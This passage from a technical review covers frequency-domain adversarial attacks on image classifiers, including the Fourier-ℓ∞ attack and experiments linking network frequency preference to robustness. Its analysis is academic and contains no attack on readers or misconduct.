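Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency perturbations work better because of their frequency or only because there are fewer directions to search. They masked the perturbation's cosine coefficients to keep only low, middle, high or randomly chosen ones, with the same number in each case. They attacked networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using gradient steps with momentum and a pixel-ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. Low-frequency perturbations always did better than the other three kinds, so the smaller search space does not explain their advantage.

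Compared with the unrestricted attack, every frequency restriction weakened the attack on NASNet, an ordinarily trained network. Against an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency restriction helped single-step attacks and attacks that had to produce a specific wrong label. It did not help ten-step attacks that could produce any wrong label, where the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently.

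The largest gains came when the attacker computed a perturbation on this network and used it against four top defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence preprocessed the image, for example by denoising or randomly resizing it, before passing it to the network. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often against the winning defence as they did against the same network without the preprocessing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had reduced the networks' vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies.

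The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the unrestricted attack had a success rate of 54.6% at 8/255. Keeping 16 of the 32 frequencies in each direction lowered this to 46.4%, and keeping four lowered it to 26.5%. A suggested explanation is that images of 32 by 32 pixels have too few frequencies for the restriction to help.

These attacks limit the pixel-ℓ∞ size of a perturbation and the frequencies it may contain, but not its strength at each frequency, so they do not test the advantage that norm duality predicts. They also targeted only convolutional networks.

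### The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack

Faghri and colleagues designed an attack with exactly the limit in their corollary. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and v a step whose Fourier coefficients may not exceed ε in magnitude. The Fourier transform preserves inner products, so the step changes the loss, to first order, by

$$g\cdot v=\sum_k \overline{\hat g_k}\,\hat v_k\ \le\ \sum_k|\hat g_k|\,|\hat v_k|\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|\hat g\|_1 .$$

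Both inequalities become equalities when each coefficient of the step has the phase of the gradient's coefficient and the largest magnitude allowed:

$$\hat v_k=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g_k}{|\hat g_k|}.$$

This step keeps the conjugate symmetry of the gradient's coefficients, so the result is a real image. Applied to pixels instead of frequencies, the same formula gives the sign of each pixel's gradient, which is the step Goodfellow and colleagues used for the pixel-ℓ∞ norm.

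For example, the gradient g = (5, 3, 1, 3) has Fourier coefficients (6, 2, 0, 2). With ε = 1, the step has coefficients (1, 1, 0, 1), or (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) in pixels. It raises the loss by 10, the sum of the magnitudes of g's coefficients. The pixel-ℓ∞ step would be (1, 1, 1, 1).

One such step is the best attack on a linear classifier. A deep network's gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so the attack repeats the step and shrinks any accumulated coefficient larger than ε back to that size without changing its phase. An attacker can restrict the perturbation to low or high frequencies by setting a separate limit for each frequency.

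With the length-preserving scaling, the longest perturbations allowed under a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit and a pixel-ℓ∞ limit have the same Euclidean length, √n ε, but they can look very different. On a 32 by 32 image with ε = 8/255, the Fourier limit lets the attacker change one pixel from black to white but restricts a single wave to an amplitude of 0.5/255. This may be why Faghri and colleagues found Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations concentrated on details of the object, while their pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations looked like random noise.

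### CIFAR-10 defences under that attack

They ran the attack on about 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. One network was trained normally, and ten were adversarially trained against pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations. Nine entries, one of them listed twice, were adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The other six were trained against corruptions such as noise and blur, most of them without adversarial examples.

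For the deep networks, Faghri and colleagues defined the maximal ε as the largest perturbation size at which accuracy on attacked test images was at most 1% below ordinary test accuracy. They tested sizes up to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255, running two gradient attacks for 20 iterations each. This measure depends on the most fragile images, since accuracy falls by 1% at sizes much smaller than those that make a typical image vulnerable. It is also an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might succeed at smaller sizes.

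Networks trained against corruptions reached a maximal ε similar to that of the adversarially trained networks. At ε = 20/255, every network had almost zero accuracy. The paper therefore describes the attack as strong against current defences, which at first seems to contradict the prediction that convolutional networks resist such attacks well.

But the prediction is relative. Under the Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 20/255, a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 2.5 per colour channel, and an attack of that length would defeat most classifiers under any norm. A single wave within this limit can have an amplitude of only 1.25/255. Tsuzuku and Sato fooled CIFAR-10 networks with waves of amplitude 10/255, eight times as large. The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack is effective because it combines all frequencies, each at a strength that would have little effect alone.

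Low-frequency attacks needed a larger budget. In the main example, ε = 8/255 was enough for the unrestricted and high-frequency attacks on the ordinarily trained network, but the low-frequency attack failed until ε reached 50/255. Other examples used 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low. Yin and colleagues likewise found that ordinary networks are most robust at the lowest frequencies. Bandwidth may explain some of the difference. Near one image, a band-limited attacker can change the loss by at most ε times the sum of |ĝ_k| over the permitted frequencies, so a band with fewer frequencies requires a larger ε even if the network is equally sensitive to each.

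### The missing comparison

For nonlinear networks, Faghri and colleagues proved a result under the assumption that the score f is exactly linear within some distance of every training image. A network with this property is then robust at size ε, up to that distance, if

$$y_i f(x_i)>\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_*\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Robustness to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations depends on the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. A deep network would need this norm to be small relative to its scores to share the linear network's advantage, but no theorem shows that gradient descent on a deep image classifier makes it so. Even a small norm does not guarantee robustness when the network curves sharply, and a network with almost no gradient at the training images can look robust without being so.

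Among these studies, only Tsuzuku and Sato attacked a non-convolutional network, and they tested single waves without matching margins. Yin and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues used convolutional networks. Faghri and colleagues report no non-convolutional baseline for their deep experiments, and their networks also differ in training, so a high or low maximal ε cannot be attributed to convolution.

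The closest substitute is an estimate from the norms that Ortega Caro and colleagues measured in linear networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10. Relative to ‖β̂‖₂, ‖β̂‖₁ was smallest for full-width filters and largest for short ones, with the fully connected network in between. By this estimate, full-width filters have the predicted advantage against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, but short filters do worse than the fully connected network. RobustBench networks use short filters, so even a careful comparison might not find the advantage in them. The estimate is based on average norms, not on attacks.

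### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which could serve as the missing baseline. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* tested FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes PGD. Under each attack, the middle and high frequencies of the adversarial images accounted for much of the convolutional networks' loss of accuracy. But the study filtered images produced by standard attacks, which do not limit the perturbation at each frequency. It therefore shows which frequencies those attacks used, not the smallest perturbation that would succeed under a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit.

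It also proposes filtering out the middle and high frequencies to make convolutional networks less vulnerable. This can help if the attacker computed the perturbation without knowing about the filter, but an attacker who knows about it can search the remaining frequencies. Guo and colleagues had already used low-frequency perturbations to get past JPEG compression, which removes mostly high frequencies.

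*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) applies frequency-domain attacks to models that process images together with text. In *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied networks that detect computer-generated faces. They adjusted the spectra of fake images to match those of real ones, which let the fakes evade detectors without any access to the detectors themselves. The detectors had learned to rely on high frequencies mainly because the fake images in their training data differed most from real ones there.

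*Beyond Compression* (2026) examines the claim that self-attention, which transformers use to combine image patches, weakens high frequencies as depth increases. It measures which frequency information remains accessible at each layer, but does not attack the networks. If the claim is correct, a transformer's robustness profile would reflect its own frequency preference, so a fully connected network would be a cleaner baseline than a transformer for testing the effect of convolution.

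## Experiments that change the frequency content of data or networks

Caro and colleagues hypothesize that short convolutional filters make a network prefer high image frequencies, and that this preference makes it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations at those frequencies. Experiments that change the training images or the network and then measure frequency preference or robustness give stronger evidence for these causal links than comparisons of finished networks. Such comparisons cannot establish causation because the networks also differ in accuracy and training.

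### Distance to the boundary within one band

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency band, from the lowest to the highest. For each image, they used the discrete cosine transform and a version of DeepFool restricted to one band to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation in that band that changes the network's answer.

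For a linear predictor, this distance is |s|/‖β_B‖₂, where s is the image's score and β_B is the part of β in band B. If the bands cover the whole spectrum without overlapping, the unrestricted distance d follows from the band distances d_B:

$$\frac{1}{d^2}=\sum_B\frac{1}{d_B^2}.$$

The smallest band distances therefore largely determine d. Suppose that the distance is 1 in the low half of the spectrum and 4 in the high half. The unrestricted distance d is then 0.97, and if the network stopped using high frequencies and its scores stayed the same, d would rise only to 1. If both distances were 1, the same change would raise d from 0.71 to 1. A change in frequency preference can have a large or negligible effect on robustness, depending on which bands had the smallest distances.

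Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first tried their method on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the label. For a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 within the other 99 directions together. For logistic regression, the distances were 2.5 and 38.3. Both classifiers remained somewhat sensitive to the uninformative directions, which is unavoidable with a finite training set.

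On MNIST and ImageNet, convolutional networks had small distances at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the distances were fairly even across the spectrum. Different architectures trained on the same data set showed similar trends, which suggests that the images affect the distances more than the architecture does.

### Exchanging low and high frequencies in the images

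To test this, the group swapped the low and high frequencies of every image by reversing the order of its cosine coefficients in both directions. This preserves all the information and every ℓ2 distance between images. If the architecture determined the preference, the networks should still have been most sensitive to low frequencies.

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks trained on the exchanged images had small distances at high frequencies and large ones at low frequencies, though this was not an exact reversal of the original pattern. On CIFAR-10 the original distances were so even that the reversal was hard to see, but it appeared clearly after adversarial training. For these networks, the training images largely determined which frequencies had small distances.

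The architecture still affected accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy (%) of adversarially trained networks under an ℓ2 attack, with a perturbation limit of 2 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

| Data set and network | Ordinary training, original images | Ordinary training, exchanged | Adversarial training, original, attacked | Adversarial training, exchanged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
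| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 52.4 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 54.9 | 42.3 |

With ordinary training, the exchange lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points. With adversarial training, it lowered accuracy under attack by 12 to 15 points and accuracy on clean images by 2 to 9. A fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights would not be affected, because the exchange only rotates or reflects the input space. The drops must therefore come from the convolutional design, or from training settings that suit ordinary images better, which the group did not tune for the exchanged images.

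Frequency may not be the only reason for the losses, because exchanging the frequencies also changes a pattern differently depending on its position. On four pixels, a dot at the first position becomes (0.92, −0.38, 0, 0), and a dot at the second becomes (−0.38, −0.92, 0, 0), which is not a shifted copy of the first result. A convolutional filter that recognises the pattern in one place may therefore miss it in another. Multiplying the pixels by alternating signs would have exchanged the frequencies without this side effect.

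### Removing frequencies from the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only the lowest 16 of the 32 frequencies in each direction. Its distances at high frequencies were much larger than those of a DenseNet-121 trained on the original images. It classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.5% of the filtered test images correctly, so it had come to depend on high frequencies.

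A ResNet-18 trained instead on MNIST digits without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy on such digits, and its distances at low frequencies grew. The architecture could therefore use high frequencies that networks trained on ordinary digits mostly ignored.

Further training can also change the preference. The group trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images, and it correctly classified 86.6% of low-pass test images and 57.3% of high-pass ones. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images alone, accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10.0%, which is chance level, and the distances at high frequencies grew. Another 30 epochs on both kinds raised high-pass accuracy to 59.1% and reduced those distances.

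In a full-width linear network, by contrast, images without high frequencies produce no gradient at those frequencies, so the corresponding coefficients of β would not change unless weight decay shrank them. Short filters, nonlinear units and the group's use of weight decay could each explain why the deep network lost its high-frequency boundaries.

These experiments confirm that the data affect the frequency preference, and that the preference affects how large a perturbation in each band must be to change the network's prediction. They do not show that filtering the training images makes a network more robust to unrestricted attacks, since those attacks can use the frequencies that remain.

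### Directions that an architecture can learn from

The same group did find strong effects of architecture on artificial data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, created a separate classification task for each wave pattern v on a 32 by 32 greyscale image. Every image was

$$x=\epsilon\,y\,v+w,$$

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and w is Gaussian noise with no component along v. With ε = 1 and a noise level of 3 in every other direction, the wave was weak but perfectly informative. A linear classifier only had to project the image onto v. Each task had 10,000 training images.

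Logistic regression solved the task at every frequency, but the convolutional networks generalised well for some waves and poorly for others, even though all except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly. The frequencies at which they generalised well differed between LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. At a noise level of 0.5, some waves still took many more training steps than others.

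Pooling was a major cause. When the group removed all pooling layers, test accuracy became roughly equal across frequencies and improved overall, although the networks then had more capacity to memorise the noise. Average pooling shows why. It first blurs the input with a fixed filter m and then keeps only every S-th value, which makes S different frequencies indistinguishable. Let ℓ be the frequency of the informative wave and A the set of the S − 1 other frequencies that pooling merges with it. The squared signal-to-noise ratio after pooling is then proportional to

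$$\frac{|\hat m_\ell|^2}{\sum_{j\in A}|\hat m_j|^2}.$$

The numerator measures how much of the wave survives the blur, and the denominator measures how much noise from other frequencies is added to it. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the alternating pattern.

If the blur does not remove a wave completely, earlier layers can compensate by amplifying it before pooling, but training is still slower for waves that the blur weakens. In a simplified linear model, the signal's contribution to the curvature of the loss is proportional to the square of the pooling filter's response. Pooling can also break the symmetry between low and high frequencies, which filter width alone cannot do, because alternating the signs of the trainable filters' weights leaves the fixed pooling weights unchanged.

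The group then looked for an architecture's preferred directions without restricting them to waves. They drew many random starting weights, computed the input gradient for each, and ranked directions by how much these gradients varied along them. They called the ranked list the network's neural anisotropy directions. Test accuracy fell steadily as they moved the informative pattern from the first direction in the list to the last. The list did not simply run from low to high frequencies, and for ResNet-18 the leading directions combined many separate frequencies.

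This kind of preference differs from Fourier sparsity because the method detects which patterns an architecture favours before training, whereas Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem concerns how many frequencies remain afterwards. In their full-width linear network with Gaussian initial weights, every Fourier coefficient of β has the same average squared magnitude at the start, so the method would find no preferred direction, even though training then makes β sparse.

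Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the directions a network prefers before training also matter for real images. In the first, researchers replaced a small part of each training image with a signal of strength 0.05 that encoded the image's class. When the signal lay along the most preferred directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and performed very badly on unaltered test images. When it lay along the least preferred directions, the network mostly ignored it and generalised almost normally. In the second experiment, researchers reversed the order of the preferred directions in all images. Several architectures still fitted the training set, but their test accuracy fell significantly.

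Architecture therefore affected the networks' preferred directions, and pooling was one cause. Photographs can hide this effect because their low frequencies are much stronger than the rest, which would explain why the distances on MNIST and ImageNet followed the data. The experiments with preferred directions measured accuracy and did not attack the networks, so they do not show whether removing pooling would change robustness.

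### Adversarial training and learned frequency masks

Adversarial training changes robustness directly, so it can show whether frequency preference changes too. *Hold me tight!* found, as Yin and colleagues had, that this training mainly reduced sensitivity to high frequencies. The distance to the decision boundary grew at all frequencies, but most at high ones. On CIFAR-10, this happened even though the perturbations added during training had almost all their energy at low frequencies. When the low and high frequencies of the images were exchanged, both patterns reversed.

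Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of training to small shifts in the examples. They tested the idea on artificial data that a network could separate along either of two directions. Along the first, the classes lay a distance ε on each side of zero, so a straight boundary could separate them. Along the second, the classes alternated, with much wider gaps between them. Below ε = 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and almost ignored the first direction. Above ε = 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary, which was less robust because the alternating pattern would have allowed distances of about 5. Small perturbations along one direction can therefore make a network stop using another.

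Most of the gain in robustness must come from the smaller increases in distance at low frequencies. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet already had a high-frequency distance much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. By the formula for combining bands, even a large further increase at high frequencies would barely change the unrestricted distance.

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks* (2022). They froze a trained network and multiplied the Fourier coefficients of its input images by a mask of adjustable weights. They trained the mask to keep the loss on each image unchanged while an ℓ1 penalty pushed its weights towards zero. The surviving frequencies are the ones the network needs, as in the later filters of Basile and colleagues.

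The experiments used the convolutional network VGG11 and greyscale images from five ImageNet classes, 4,710 for training and 1,934 for validation. The masks reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.6% to 89.2% for the ordinary network and from 79.6% to 79.0% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's mask had more energy at low frequencies, but the shift depended on the orientation of the waves, which averaging over all orientations would hide.

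Training on randomly rescaled images shifted the masks towards low frequencies, random rotation shifted them towards high frequencies, and random translation had a mixed effect. Karantzas and colleagues did not report the adversarial robustness of these networks, so their results don't show whether a preference for low frequencies brings robustness without adversarial training.

Karantzas and colleagues also learned a separate mask for each image. These masks kept very few frequencies. The filtered images looked like textures that people could not recognise, but the network still classified all of them correctly. Applying an image's mask to its adversarial version restored the correct answer in 58.8% of cases. They take this as strong evidence that the attack relies mostly on frequencies outside the mask.

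Another explanation is that the mask carries information about the correct class. Each mask was trained with the true label, and a linear classifier predicted the class from the mask alone with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 16.4% when the labels were shuffled. Such a mask could push an attacked image back towards its correct class regardless of which frequencies the attack used. Testing masks from other images of the same class would help separate the two explanations.

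Adversarial training produced a preference for low frequencies in both studies. This does not test whether frequency preference causes vulnerability, as the chain proposes, because the studies changed robustness and observed the effect on preference.

### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

Shao and colleagues tested that direction by changing the preference and then attacking the networks. They used ResNet-18 and 50 ImageNet classes, as in their experiments with networks guided by the visual cortex. In those experiments, seven networks had been trained to match activity in seven successive regions of the human visual system, and four control networks had no meaningful guidance. Robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy from 28 to 56 cycles per image, a band people rely on to recognise objects, and with the share below 3.5 cycles (rank correlation 0.87). It fell with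 the share from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). Based on these correlations alone, either of the two lower bands could have been the source of the robustness.

The intervention scrambled only the phases of the chosen frequencies, which moves the crests of the waves and destroys shapes but leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged. Training on such images should encourage a network to ignore the scrambled bands. For each condition, five networks were trained from different starting weights and attacked with PGD at seven pixel-ℓ∞ sizes, from 1/255 to 7/255. Robustness was measured as the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

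The networks learned to rely more on the intended bands, judging by the spectra of their adversarial perturbations. Steering them towards the 28-to-56 band reduced their robustness more when a larger share of the images was scrambled. Networks trained on a mixture of images that preserved this band and images that preserved the lowest frequencies were also less robust than ordinarily trained networks.

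To compare the modest gains from low-frequency steering with those of the guided networks, they trained further low-frequency networks under matching conditions, including the same pretrained starting point. These networks' preference for low frequencies shifted two to four times as much as that of the guided networks. But a network steered towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the seven guided ones, and one trained with a mixture of broader low-frequency masks only matched the network guided by a single intermediate region. If the preference were the main cause of robustness, these larger shifts should have produced larger gains.

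They also ran the reverse test, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the 28-to-56-cycle band reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Both bands may therefore contain useful information, but a preference for either may not be enough to make a network robust. Filtering the images instead of scrambling them changed the preferences less cleanly and did not improve robustness. Filtering only removes some frequencies, whereas scrambling makes them misleading.

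One reason for the weak link is that the frequencies in a perturbation do not determine its size, even for a linear predictor. Moving all of a linear predictor's weight to low frequencies can make it less robust if its scores shrink by a larger factor than its norm. Measuring the distance to the decision boundary within each band, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did, would show whether steering made the networks more robust in the neglected bands, less robust in the favoured ones, or both.

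Shao and colleagues changed only the training images, so their result does not rule out an effect of frequency bias built into the architecture. They cite work by Li and colleagues in which a fixed low-pass filter in front of the network improved adversarial robustness. The filter also changes the gradients that an attacker follows, so part of the gain could come from a weaker attack. Caro and colleagues changed the architecture more directly by widening the filters, but they measured the spectrum of β, not the size of the smallest successful perturbation. A stronger test would vary the filter width or remove the pooling layers, match the networks for accuracy, and attack them in each frequency band with a method that does not depend on their gradients.
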